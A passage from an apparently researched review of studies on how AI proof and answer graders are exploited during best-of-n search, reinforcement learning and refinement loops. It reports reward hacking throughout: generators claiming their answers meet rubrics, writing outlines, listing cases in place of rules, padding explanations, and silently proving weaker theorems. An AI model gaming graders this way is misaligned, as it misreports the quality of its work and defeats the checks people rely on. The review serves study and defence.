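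Reddy M and Karmakar also measure a grader by the ratio of its selected reward to the oracle's, as in the last column of the earlier table. In the replication, this ratio fell from 0.94 for both graders to 0.32 for the simple grader and 0.59 for the stronger one at n = 4,096. The ratio can fall without over-optimisation, as it did for the stronger grader, whose selected programs were improving but more slowly than the oracle's.

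The results were similar when language models graded Python programs without running them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, which counted as correct if they passed unit tests. On 60 simple problems, with Haiku as the grader, the ratio fell from 0.84 at n = 2 to 0.73 at n = 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance.

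The researchers then searched each batch of 32 programs for the one that Haiku had overrated most. On 13% of the problems where programs differed in quality, they found a program that passed at most a fifth of the tests but that Haiku scored at 0.8 or higher. Nobody had asked the generator to write deceptive code. The search used the test results, so it shows that the batches contained such programs but not that best-of-n would have picked them.

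### Discarding good work during a search

Some systems use the grader before solutions are complete. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies beam search, in which the generator writes several versions of the next step and the grader keeps the most promising partial solutions. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The paper compares beam search with writing the same number of complete solutions independently, and measures coverage, the share of problems on which at least one finished solution has the right answer.

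The table gives the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between search and independent sampling on the MATH problems. The generator was DeepSeekMath 7B, and the grader estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer.

| Difficulty level | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
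| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |

Search did better when each method produced one solution, partly because it considered eight versions of every step of that solution. When each method produced 32 solutions, search did worse at every difficulty level, and by the most on the hardest problems.

Yu and colleagues traced between 77% and 89% of the failures to selection. In those cases, the generator had written a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but the grader had discarded every such solution. When the grader picks a wrong proof in best-of-n, a sound one remains in the batch, and a better grader could still find it. Beam search permanently removes good partial solutions, so false negatives do more harm there.

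One result is closer to over-optimisation. The researchers kept eight partial solutions at each step but had the grader choose them from a larger number of candidates, which strengthened selection by the same flawed grader. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

In the curves so far, a wrong proof is worth nothing, but in practice it can be worse than no proof because someone may rely on it. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) penalised wrong answers in experiments on code. A model wrote programs until one passed a limited set of unit tests, and that program was then checked against a more thorough set. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and giving up after K attempts earned zero.

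The best number of attempts, K, was often below 10, even when computation was assumed to cost nothing. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that first passes on the fiftieth attempt is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first. For some weak models and high costs, the best K was zero.

The effect also appears in the earlier example with 50 problems the generator could solve half the time and 50 it couldn't solve at all. If each sound proof earns one point and each wrong one loses one, the total score is about 19 with one sample per problem, peaks at 32 with four samples, and falls to about −3 with 64.

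Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. A weak model cannot catch up with a strong one through more attempts if its passing programs are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. An audit of a grader on a strong generator's proofs may therefore understate what share of the proofs it accepts from a weaker generator are wrong.

### Predicting the turn from a small sample

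Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, under best-of-n, expected true quality either moves in one direction as n increases or has exactly one turning point, whatever the relationship between score and quality. If this holds, a few points on an over-optimisation curve might be enough to predict the rest.

As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose a grader ranks all the generator's proofs and the top 1% are sound, the next 9% wrong, the next 40% sound and the bottom half wrong. The chance that best-of-n selects a sound proof is

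0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.99^n.

It rises from 41% at n = 1 to 63% at n = 3, falls to 29% at n = 25, and then rises towards 100%, so the curve has two turning points. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which includes the case of a single blind spot at the top of the scale.

Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to choose n. Their method takes a set of outputs with both grader scores and true scores, ranks them by grader score and calculates the n at which expected true quality stops rising. They tested it on general text, with up to 12,600 responses to each prompt. For proofs, it is difficult to get enough true scores from the top of the ranking, where flawed proofs in the grader's blind spots would be.

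### What 16 samples can reveal

A test with n = 16 can detect common errors. If 5% of a generator's proofs exploit a blind spot in the grader, 56% of batches of 16 will contain at least one. If the grader prefers that proof to one worth four more points, the average mark falls by about 2.2 points, which should be visible even with 29 problems.

An experiment with 29 problems and 16 proofs for each would probably miss a rare blind spot. If one proof in 1,000 exploits the blind spot, only 1.6% of batches of 16 contain such a proof, and the chance that the full pool of 464 proofs contains even one is about 37%. On average, the blind spot would affect fewer than one of the 29 problems and lower the average mark by about 0.06 points. In the earlier worked example with a blind spot of this size, best-of-16 selects a sound proof 96% of the time and the curve is still rising.

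Redrawing subsets reuses the same 16 proofs, so it can't introduce a kind of error that none of them contains. The strong result for ProofGrader is therefore good evidence about selection from small batches of o3's proofs, but weak evidence about selection from thousands.

Experts do not need to mark every proof in a larger test. Suppose a generator writes 3,000 proofs of one problem and the grader scores them all. In a random subset of 300, the highest-scored proof is among the pool's 30 highest-scored about 96% of the time. Experts can therefore estimate true quality at n = 300 quite closely by marking only those 30. If blind-spot proofs occur once in a thousand, the pool also has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, and the experts will see it if the grader ranks such proofs highest.

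Tied scores make expert checking harder. If 600 proofs all receive full marks, there is no top 30, so experts have to mark a random sample of the 600. If all 30 proofs in that sample are sound, up to about 10% of the 600 could still be wrong at the 95% confidence level.

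## Reinforcement learning experiments that counted the grader's errors

A best-of-16 test can miss a type of flawed proof that the grader accepts if the generator rarely writes it before training but often does afterwards. To find out whether this happens, researchers can train the generator, save its outputs at several steps, and re-mark them with a more reliable check than the grader that supplied the rewards. This measures the grader's false positive rate on the outputs that training produces. It also shows whether true quality is falling or only lagging behind the grader score, which the score alone cannot show.

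Having experts mark prose proofs at every step would cost too much, so the experiment closest to proof grading uses formal proofs, which Lean can check.

### A prover rewarded partly by predictions of Lean's verdict

Lean's verdicts are reliable but can be slow. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained a prover with 8 billion parameters that wrote 1,024 proofs per training step. Even with 64 checks running at once, Lean took about 420 seconds per step, or 40% of the total time. The researchers therefore trained language models to predict Lean's verdict, using 4.84 million programs that Lean had already judged. These predictors are the graders, and Lean's verdicts are the ground truth.

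They compared three graders:

- ModernBERT, with 395 million parameters, reads a proof and classifies it as valid or invalid. It sees only the beginning and end of very long proofs.
- The one-token classifier, with 8 billion parameters, reads a proof and outputs "true" or "false".
- The two-stage grader starts with the one-token classifier. If a proof passes, another model with 4 billion parameters copies it out and inserts the messages it expects from Lean. The proof passes only if this model predicts no error.

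The two-stage grader agreed with Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs by other provers. The model that predicts Lean's messages sometimes overlooks an invented lemma. One attempted proof that the group elements x and g⁻¹xg have the same order relied on a lemma called "orderOf_conj". Lean did not recognise the lemma, but the model predicted no error. A grader of prose proofs faces the same difficulty when a proof cites a theorem that doesn't exist.

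During training, Lean and the two-stage grader started checking each batch at the same time. The grader finished after about 90 seconds. Proofs that Lean had checked by then got Lean's verdict, the others got the grader's prediction, and the program cancelled the unfinished Lean checks. Proofs that failed simple tests, for example because they contained no code, couldn't earn a reward from the prediction. Lean supplied about 43% of the verdicts. The graders stayed frozen throughout training.

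The researchers also trained the prover with other sources of reward, starting each run from the same point. The table shows each grader's false positive rate at three training steps and the prover's success rate, after about 170 steps, on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems stated in Lean. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@32 is the share solved at least once in 32 attempts. All figures are percentages.

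| Source of reward | False positives, step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 53.8 | 72.8 |
| Lean only, 60-second limit per proof | – | – | – | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| Lean only, 13-second limit per proof | – | – | – | 59.8 | 69.7 |
| Lean and two-stage grader | 17.8 | 25.7 | 28.9 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| Lean and one-token classifier | 37.0 | 56.9 | 74.1 | 57.6 | 70.3 |
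| Lean and ModernBERT | 87.6 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 48.4 | 63.1 |
| Two-stage grader only | – | – | – | 59.0 | 70.7 |

The prover improved almost as much with the two-stage grader as with Lean alone, although the grader was passing more of the prover's wrong proofs. True quality rose with the one-token classifier but stayed well below that of the Lean-only run, and it fell below its starting level with ModernBERT. Each row comes from a single training run, but a second run with Lean and the two-stage grader gave a similar pass@1 of 62.7%.

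A rising false positive rate doesn't prove that a prover has learned to exploit its grader. As training removes proofs with obvious errors, the remaining wrong proofs become harder to spot, so the rate could rise without any new kind of error. That explanation is not enough for the ModernBERT run, because sound proofs became rarer. If v is the share of proofs that are sound, t the share of sound proofs that pass and f the false positive rate, then

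accuracy = v·t + (1 − v)(1 − f).

ModernBERT's accuracy fell from 58.2% at step 25 to 29.0% at step 125. If it passed sound proofs at least as often as wrong ones, the share of the prover's proofs that were sound fell from between 52% and 61% to about 29% over those steps. Meanwhile, the share that ModernBERT passed rose from at most 94% to more than 99%. The prover over-optimised the grader score, although the full reward also included Lean's verdicts and may have risen less or not at all.

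ModernBERT failed partly because its pass mark was too low. On the benchmark, it scored a valid proof above an invalid one 86% of the time, but the researchers left its pass mark at 0.5, which let through most wrong proofs from the start. They had raised the one-token classifier's pass mark to 0.86 after tests on separate data, but its false positive rate still doubled.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*. They warn that auditing a grader on a fixed set of outputs may understate how many exploitable errors it makes during training, and add that nobody had measured this directly. The figures from Milikic and colleagues support the warning. On a saved set of 24,576 attempts, the two-stage grader passed 11.6% of the wrong proofs, less than half its rate at step 250 of the training run in which it helped determine the reward.

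### Why the mixed rewards kept pace with Lean

The two-stage grader alone brought pass@1 to 59.0%, so Lean's verdicts, which arrive in time to change the reward, probably account for much of the remaining gain to 62.2%. If a proof's checking time was unrelated to whether the grader wrongly accepted it, about 15% of wrong proofs would have earned a reward at step 125, compared with the grader's own false positive rate of 26%. The same calculation gives 34% for the run with the one-token classifier and 71% for the run with ModernBERT.

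These are rough estimates, because Lean finishes the quick checks first and the grader may do worse on the slow ones. But on the saved set, the mixed verdicts agreed with Lean's full verdicts 92.5% of the time, versus 86.2% for the two-stage grader alone. The grader also kept passing sound proofs more often than wrong ones. Under that condition, random errors only slow learning in Rad and colleagues' model.

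Lean-only training makes errors too, because even a correct proof earns no reward if it exceeds the time limit. When the researchers gave 870 proofs that had timed out ten minutes each, Lean finished checking 797 and accepted 463. The two-stage grader had predicted success for 371 of those 463. With the 60-second limit, only about 2% of all attempts lost a reward this way. Training with the 13-second limit, which takes as long per step as the mixed method, did more harm and left pass@1 at 59.8%.

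Under the mixed method, a prover can gain by writing wrong proofs that take Lean a long time to check, because a lenient grader then decides their reward. In the ModernBERT run, Lean's share of the verdicts fell from 36.7% to 28.5% by step 125 and then recovered to 33.4%. This is consistent with the prover shifting toward such proofs but doesn't establish it.

The close match with Lean-only training also covers only about 170 steps. The two-stage grader's false positive rate was still rising slowly at step 250, so a longer run could end differently. The researchers suggest retraining the grader between rounds on the Lean verdicts collected during training, but they did not try it.

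### Mathematical problems with final answers

Training has also made answers worse on mathematical problems that need only a final answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) treated GPT-4o's marks as correct and had it re-mark answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. When a fine-tuned language model supplied the reward, the reward eventually diverged from GPT-4o's marks, which then fell steeply. Gupta and Joshi place the divergence near step 450. The reward did not diverge in this way when it came from a program that compared answers by fixed rules, but the program wrongly rejected some correct answers, which limited what the generator learned.

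In another of Gupta and Joshi's experiments, a language model marked answers to MATH problems as pass or fail. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the generator learned to submit empty answers, which the grader accepted. In a third experiment, a small generator's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when its reward for whole solutions came from a model built to score individual reasoning steps.

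Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a grader of arithmetic problems to find out which ones a generator learns to exploit during training. With an accurate grader, the generator reached 85.6% accuracy. When the grader also passed any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the grader passed such answers only half the time, the generator did not learn to exploit the error. An ordinary attempt at these problems succeeds more than half the time once the generator has learned the task, so inserting the word offers no advantage. On a proof problem that the generator almost never solves, exploiting even an occasional grader error could receive more reward than a genuine attempt.

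The damage in these experiments depended on how much the trick improved an answer's chance of reward and how often the generator used it before training. The grader's overall error rate predicted the damage poorly.

### Claims to have done the work

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a model on scores from a marking scheme. Experiments with it mostly use tasks from medicine, science and general instruction-following rather than mathematical proofs. A few of the science questions ask for a derivation, and a generator can earn points on these by saying it has supplied one.

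*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning. In imitation, the small model copied complete answers by a larger model that had seen the marking scheme and been told to maximise the score. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the small model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word or word fragment. The small model then underwent reinforcement learning, with the language model Qwen3-32B as a fixed grader.

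After imitation, the generator increasingly wrote that its answers met the criteria. One question asked it to derive the Boltzmann distribution, a probability distribution from statistical physics, for particles that must keep a minimum distance apart. The generator wrote that its answer covered the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and "meets the rubric criteria". The grader gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to an answer from the OPD run that supplied actual formulas.

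The researchers measured the problem in three stages:

1. A program searched for phrases in which an answer mentioned the marking scheme or praised its own correctness, structure or length. At step 600, it flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers (75.2%) in the run that began with imitation, compared with 1.7% in the OPD run.
2. Qwen3-32B marked the flagged answers again. This time its instructions told it to give no credit for mere claims and to quote the text that met each criterion.
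3. A program removed credit if the quoted text did not appear in the answer, was only a heading, or merely called for an answer without giving one.

Re-marking lowered the average score in the imitation run from 0.830 to 0.422, and the check on quotations lowered it further to 0.404. Unflagged answers kept their original marks, so the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 points on average. In the OPD run, the score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

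Since the same model gave both sets of marks, much of the original error came from how it graded rather than from an inability to notice missing content. The flaw also weakened the training signal. In 41.2% of the groups at step 600, all eight answers got full marks, so GRPO could not use the marks to reinforce one answer over another.

The weakness remained in another run, where the larger model's instructions no longer told it to maximise the score. The generator learned to write outlines instead. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote notes such as "Provide a quantitative example" and earned 30 points out of 30. At step 896, a program flagged 42.6% of answers as likely outlines, and re-marking lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The 42.6% is a rough count because some flagged answers may have been legitimate advice.

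A gap this large shows that true quality was far below the score, but it does not show that true quality fell. In the final comparison on science questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under similarly strict rules. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.682 after imitation alone and 0.815 after imitation followed by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning had still helped at the checkpoint tested.

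### Lists of cases in place of a rule

Another way to obtain the truth is to choose a task where a program can check whether the generator has found a general rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) described trains to a model and told it which ones go east. The model had to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car", but it can also list the eastbound trains by name without finding any pattern. The task is logic rather than mathematics, but this shortcut resembles the example-checking proof.

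The flawed grader checks only whether the output assigns the right direction to each train. To measure true quality, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same output again. An output that only lists names fails this second check, which a real rule still passes.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps against the flawed grader, which stayed fixed. The grader's reward and the true reward rose together until about step 250. After that, the grader's reward kept rising while the true reward levelled off without falling, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. No gap appeared in a second run that used the renaming test as the reward.

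The behaviour also occurs in finished models. On 250 of the hardest problems, GPT-5 nano produced 184 answers that passed the flawed check but failed after renaming, while the larger GPT-5 produced one. Some answers put the list inside the syntax of a rule, which would make the shortcut harder to spot. OLMo-3 32B, an open model, never used the shortcut in 1,000 problems, but a version trained for longer with reinforcement learning used it 13 times.

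Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, did observe a fall in the true score. Their task is also outside mathematics. A program allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and a 4-billion-parameter model has to name the features that explain the decision. The researchers could calculate every minimal explanation, so they knew the true score of each output.

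One flawed grader checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the generator learned to name more features. One answer from late in training named eight when three were enough. On 96 test cases, this grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs. The harm from the flawed grader recurred in all ten replication runs, though its size varied and it was statistically clear in only seven.

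An audit before training had exposed this weakness. The researchers wrote several kinds of deliberately flawed explanation, including some with irrelevant features added, and found that the grader preferred the worse of two explanations 20.8% of the time. Auditing a proof grader with proofs that contain known errors, such as checking only examples, could likewise expose a weakness before the generator learns to exploit it.

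### Biased graders and incomplete marking schemes

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and other institutions, deliberately built a flaw into the grader. They added a bonus to the marks a language model gave whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praise for itself or particular words, and treated the marks without the bonus as correct. The language model and the bonus rule both stayed fixed. The tasks were medical questions and general instructions, none of them mathematical.

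Exploitation began in six of the eight runs, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. It tended to begin early when the rewarded feature was already as common in good answers as in bad ones. When the feature was more common in bad answers, learning the task discouraged the feature, and exploitation began later. This fits the theory of Moya and colleagues, in which errors that the grader accepts spread more easily when the changes that favour good answers also favour those errors.

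On HealthBench, an independent test that uses medical conversations and criteria written by doctors, the generator scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with no bonus. Training with a bonus for particular words raised the score only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

This pattern can also appear when the grader has no planted flaws. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the fixed grader. A panel of three newer models supplied the reference marks. These marks are weaker evidence than Lean's verdicts because the panel could share the grader's mistakes.

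Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Training against the weaker grader eventually lowered true quality as well. In the medical run graded by GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When GPT-OSS-120B was the grader, the score was still rising at the end of the run.

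Many of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit resemble errors in proof grading. In about a third, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 18%, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never made, much as a lenient proof grader fills in a missing step. The mix of errors stayed nearly the same throughout training and was similar for both graders, although the weaker one made about seven times as many.

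A stronger grader solved only part of the problem, because the marking schemes were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. After a model had medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when using the marking scheme. Without the scheme, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer and less accurate. A marking scheme for proofs that gives points for each expected lemma but deducts none for false claims would create a similar incentive.

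### Noticing the turn without a better grader

Reference marks are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the generator. They had it write answers with the marking scheme in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the scheme. The two probabilities should move closer together as training teaches the generator what the scheme rewards. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's marks and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The training grader's score peaked at or near the final step, so it gave no useful signal to stop.

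Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua gave an AI agent the training logs without the reference marks and asked it when exploitation began. Their best version's estimate was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. A simpler monitor that judged answers one step at a time missed three of the runs, because a single answer can look fine until someone compares it with earlier ones.

Moya and colleagues proved that training records alone can't guarantee detection, and this limit applies to both methods. If the generator and the grader misread a marking scheme in the same way, the probability measure could keep improving. An agent reading the logs would also have to recognise the error, and a false lemma in a long proof is harder to recognise than a sudden increase in self-praise.

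## Case reports from systems that write and revise proofs

People who build proof-writing systems often publish what went wrong. Their case reports cover stronger models and harder problems than most of the controlled experiments, and several describe refinement loops, which the training experiments did not test. But the reports are weaker evidence, because a builder usually changes several parts of a system at once, tests it on a few dozen problems, and chooses which failures to disclose.

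### Twenty-eight accepted solutions

The most thoroughly examined case is Huang and Yang's refinement loop, which accepts a solution only after the grader has passed it five times. They reported that the loop solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with each of three models, and that their grader rarely missed a critical error. On a 2025 competition for university students, the evaluation project MathArena gave the loop 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own.

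Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tried the same loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on harder material, the 30 problems in the advanced half of their benchmark, IMO-ProofBench. Eighteen of these problems were newly written. They ran the loop on each problem until it returned an accepted solution, up to 100 times. Each run had at most 30 rounds of checking and revision, and ended early after ten failed checks in a row. The loop produced accepted solutions to 28 of the 30 problems.

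Experts gave the loop 52 of the 210 available points (24.8%). With that total, at most seven solutions could have earned the full seven points, so at least 21 of the 28 accepted solutions earned less, and at least 20 scored below six. Dang and colleagues describe most of the 28 as completely wrong, based on grades from ProofAutoGrader, which has a reference solution for each problem.

The loop did improve the solutions. A single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6% on the same problems, and on the easier half of the benchmark the loop raised the score from 55.2% to 69.5%. The case shows that passing five checks was poor evidence of soundness on hard problems, but it doesn't establish over-optimisation, because nobody marked the solutions at successive stages.

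Rerunning until a proof passes probably made this worse, just as a larger best-of-n batch gives the grader more chances to accept a wrong proof. An easier competition would hide the weakness, because most runs there produce a correct proof before the grader accepts a wrong one.

### A rigorous proof of something less

Dang and colleagues traced the wrong acceptances to a loophole in the grading instructions. The generator is told not to disguise an incomplete solution, but to say when it can't solve the problem and present only substantial partial results that it can prove. The grader is told to check every step and report every error or gap. Both sets of instructions are sensible, but a grader that looks only for faulty steps can pass a correct proof of a partial result as if it solved the whole problem.

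This happened on a problem about finding all functions with a certain property. The write-up proved that 1/x is the only solution that never takes the same value twice. The loop accepted it even though it openly stated that the generator had been unable to rule out solutions that do repeat values, which was the rest of the problem.

Dang and colleagues ran the grader 20 more times on this write-up and 20 times on a copy without the admission that the proof was incomplete. The grader passed the full version six times and never passed the shortened one, a difference that chance would produce about one time in fifty. They conclude that when a write-up includes such an admission, the grader checks only whether the partial results are true.

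They call this a form of reward hacking. The label suggests more deception than the evidence supports, since the generator had followed its instructions and disclosed the gap. An obvious fix is to have the grader first decide whether the write-up claims to prove the whole statement.

It is less certain that the loophole explains most of the 28 acceptances, because the experiment covered only one write-up. Dang and colleagues also report only one run of the full procedure on each of the 30 problems, because the loop was too expensive to repeat. These runs accepted 15 solutions. ProofAutoGrader gave full marks to 14 of them and zero to the other, which was the write-up described above.

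ProofAutoGrader may account for part of the difference between one wrong acceptance in 15 and at least 21 in 28. Luong and colleagues say it tends to overestimate scores. It tends to miss errors such as inferring that B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C. It gave 14 solutions full marks, for a total of 98 points. That is nearly twice what the experts awarded after up to 100 runs per problem, so some of the 14 solutions may also be wrong.

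Repeated runs can also turn a rare grading failure into a likely one. A write-up that passes 30% of checks has about a 4% chance of passing five in a row during one run of 30 checks, but about a 98% chance of doing so in at least one of 100 runs. These figures assume that every run reaches such a write-up and that revision leaves its pass rate unchanged.

### Revision towards what the grader cannot see

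Dang and colleagues see the loophole as one instance of a wider pattern they call the Cognitive Well, in which repeated revision settles on a wrong solution that both the generator and the grader treat as basically correct.

1. The generator writes a draft with several flaws.
2. The grader lists the flaws it can detect.
3. The generator repairs, rewords or deletes the passages on the list.
4. The loop repeats until the list is empty.

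The grader's list never includes flaws it can't detect, so the loop doesn't push the generator to remove them. The comments also show the generator what gets criticised. If the grader flags a step as unjustified, the generator may supply a real argument or confidently cite a theorem that doesn't apply, and either can stop the grader from flagging the step again. Both models' weights stay fixed, so adaptation happens only in the text they exchange.

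When a system keeps revising a proof until the grader accepts it, most accepted proofs can be wrong even if the grader is hard to fool. If each revision of a proof for a hard problem has a 0.5% chance of being sound and a 2% chance of containing only flaws that the grader can't detect, and the grader rejects all other revisions, then four out of five accepted proofs will be wrong.

Dang and colleagues contrast this with a Cognitive Plateau, in which the grader keeps finding flaws that the generator can't fix. A plateau wastes computation, but the loop doesn't certify a wrong proof. A stricter grader should turn some wells into plateaus, which is one reason they preferred a strict grader even though it matched expert marks less closely.

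They offer this mechanism as a hypothesis, and their direct evidence is mostly individual runs. In one, the grader gave a completely wrong solution six points out of seven, and the run made no further progress.

### Testing a lemma away from its proof

Their remedy is to take doubtful claims out of the proof and test them separately. Suppose a long proof relies on the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The claim may look harmless when it is surrounded by correct calculations for small n. Its negation is easy to prove as a separate problem, because the expression is not prime at n = 40.

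The system of Dang and colleagues works in rounds:

1. It writes four solutions and accepts one if the grader gives it full marks three times.
2. Otherwise, a model extracts up to three claims on which the best attempts depend, and states each claim and its negation so that a reader needs no other context.
3. Fresh copies of the generator, which never see the original proof, try to prove each claim and each negation.
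4. If the grader accepts a proof of one side only, the result goes into a shared memory. If it accepts both or neither, the system records the claim as unresolved.
5. New attempts at the original problem can use the memory, except for one that starts from nothing to preserve variety.

Trying to prove both a claim and its negation gives some protection against the grader's mistakes, since a wrongly accepted proof of the claim does no harm if the system also proves the negation. But the system tests lemmas separately in this way only when no solution has received full marks three times, so a wrong proof that passes all three gradings leaves the loop before its lemmas are tested.

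To measure the benefit of the lemma stage, Dang and colleagues removed it and let the rest of the system use up to about 2.1 million tokens (words or word fragments) per problem, as many as the full system had used on its hardest problem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reduced system scored 34.3% on the 30 advanced problems and the full system scored 55%. Ten repeated runs with a cheaper model imply a standard deviation of about five percentage points in the scores. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores vary as much, the 21-point gap is about three standard deviations of the difference between two runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

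The gap doesn't show how much of the gain came from escaping Cognitive Wells, because proven lemmas also help the generator solve the problem. In one geometry problem, the system proved that three points lie on a line, which simplified the rest of the argument. Counting wrong acceptances with and without the lemma stage would have tested the Cognitive Well explanation more directly than the final scores the experiment measured.

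In another experiment, Dang and colleagues tested whether seeing the surrounding proof impairs the system's judgement of a lemma. The system tried to settle each of 73 extracted claims, either alone or with the original problem and two earlier solution attempts. It settled 30 claims alone and 25 with the extra text. The researchers emphasise that 20 of the 30 claims settled alone remained unsettled with the extra text. But their totals also imply that 15 claims were settled only with the extra text, and a split of 20 to 15 is well within chance. They also didn't test equally long but irrelevant text, so the benefit of a fresh context is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

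### One model as author and grader

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a system for research problems, unrelated to QED-Nano and QEDBench. In their first attempts, the same model wrote and graded proofs in separate calls, so the grader never saw the author's working. The grader still often missed subtle flaws, and wrong acceptances became more frequent. They suggest this happened because the two copies shared habits of reasoning. They give no counts, so their account of these failures is an impression from development work.

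They also saw generators change the problem. A generator might strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove only a special case, yet present the result as the original theorem. Every step of such a proof can be correct, as in the write-up that passed Huang and Yang's grader, but here the text doesn't mention the change. The finished system therefore starts grading by comparing the original statement word by word with the one proved.

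Other rules make the generator show its hardest work by requiring it to mark each important original step and explain it in full detail, and the grader checks this. When An and colleagues removed this requirement on two probability problems that needed matching upper and lower bounds, the generator worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper one.

With these checks in place, GPT-5.5 wrote and graded 214 candidate proofs. The grader accepted 17, and experts agreed with all 17 verdicts. Using one model in both roles therefore need not lead to many wrong acceptances, although no comparison separates the effect of the checks from that of the stronger model.

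An and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, which here means the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. Even if the 17 proofs were independent, the true share could be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level. The proofs were probably not independent, because the 214 candidates came from only 18 projects. The count also leaves out runs with other models, and the researchers withhold details of many unsuccessful projects because mathematicians are still working on those problems.

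### QED-Nano and its frozen grader

Qu and colleagues reported a more encouraging experience with QED-Nano in 2026. They trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against a frozen grader, gpt-oss-20b. Gemini 3 Pro had written a marking scheme for each of the roughly 5,000 training problems. Training used no KL penalty, so the set-up looks prone to over-optimisation.

In a run that started from the untrained base model, the training reward and the scores on two proof benchmarks all rose. The final recipe first trained the generator to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores in percent.

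| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof benchmarks, so a trick that fooled only gpt-oss-20b would not have raised those scores. This makes them better evidence than the training reward. But the two graders weren't fully independent. Gemini had written the training schemes, and Qu and colleagues had used its marks as the standard in one of the tests they ran to choose gpt-oss-20b. A fault that both graders overlook could raise every score except those in the last column.

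That column comes from problems with known final answers, and its ten-point gain is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the generator's mathematics. On IMO-ProofBench, reinforcement learning added only half a point, which is within the noise, and almost all of the improvement came from imitation.

An experienced member of the team also read a sample of proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking against Gemini. The reader agreed with Gemini on most problems, but judged one solution to a 2025 IMO problem incorrect because of an algebraic error and too many gaps. However, training had rewarded the generator for high marks from gpt-oss-20b, not Gemini, so comparing gpt-oss-20b's marks with a human's at several points in training would have been more informative.

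The choice of problems may have helped. Qu and colleagues removed problems that the base model failed on every attempt. When the generator can't solve a problem, any proof that gets full marks contains an error the grader accepted, so the filter removed some of the problems most likely to reinforce flawed proofs.

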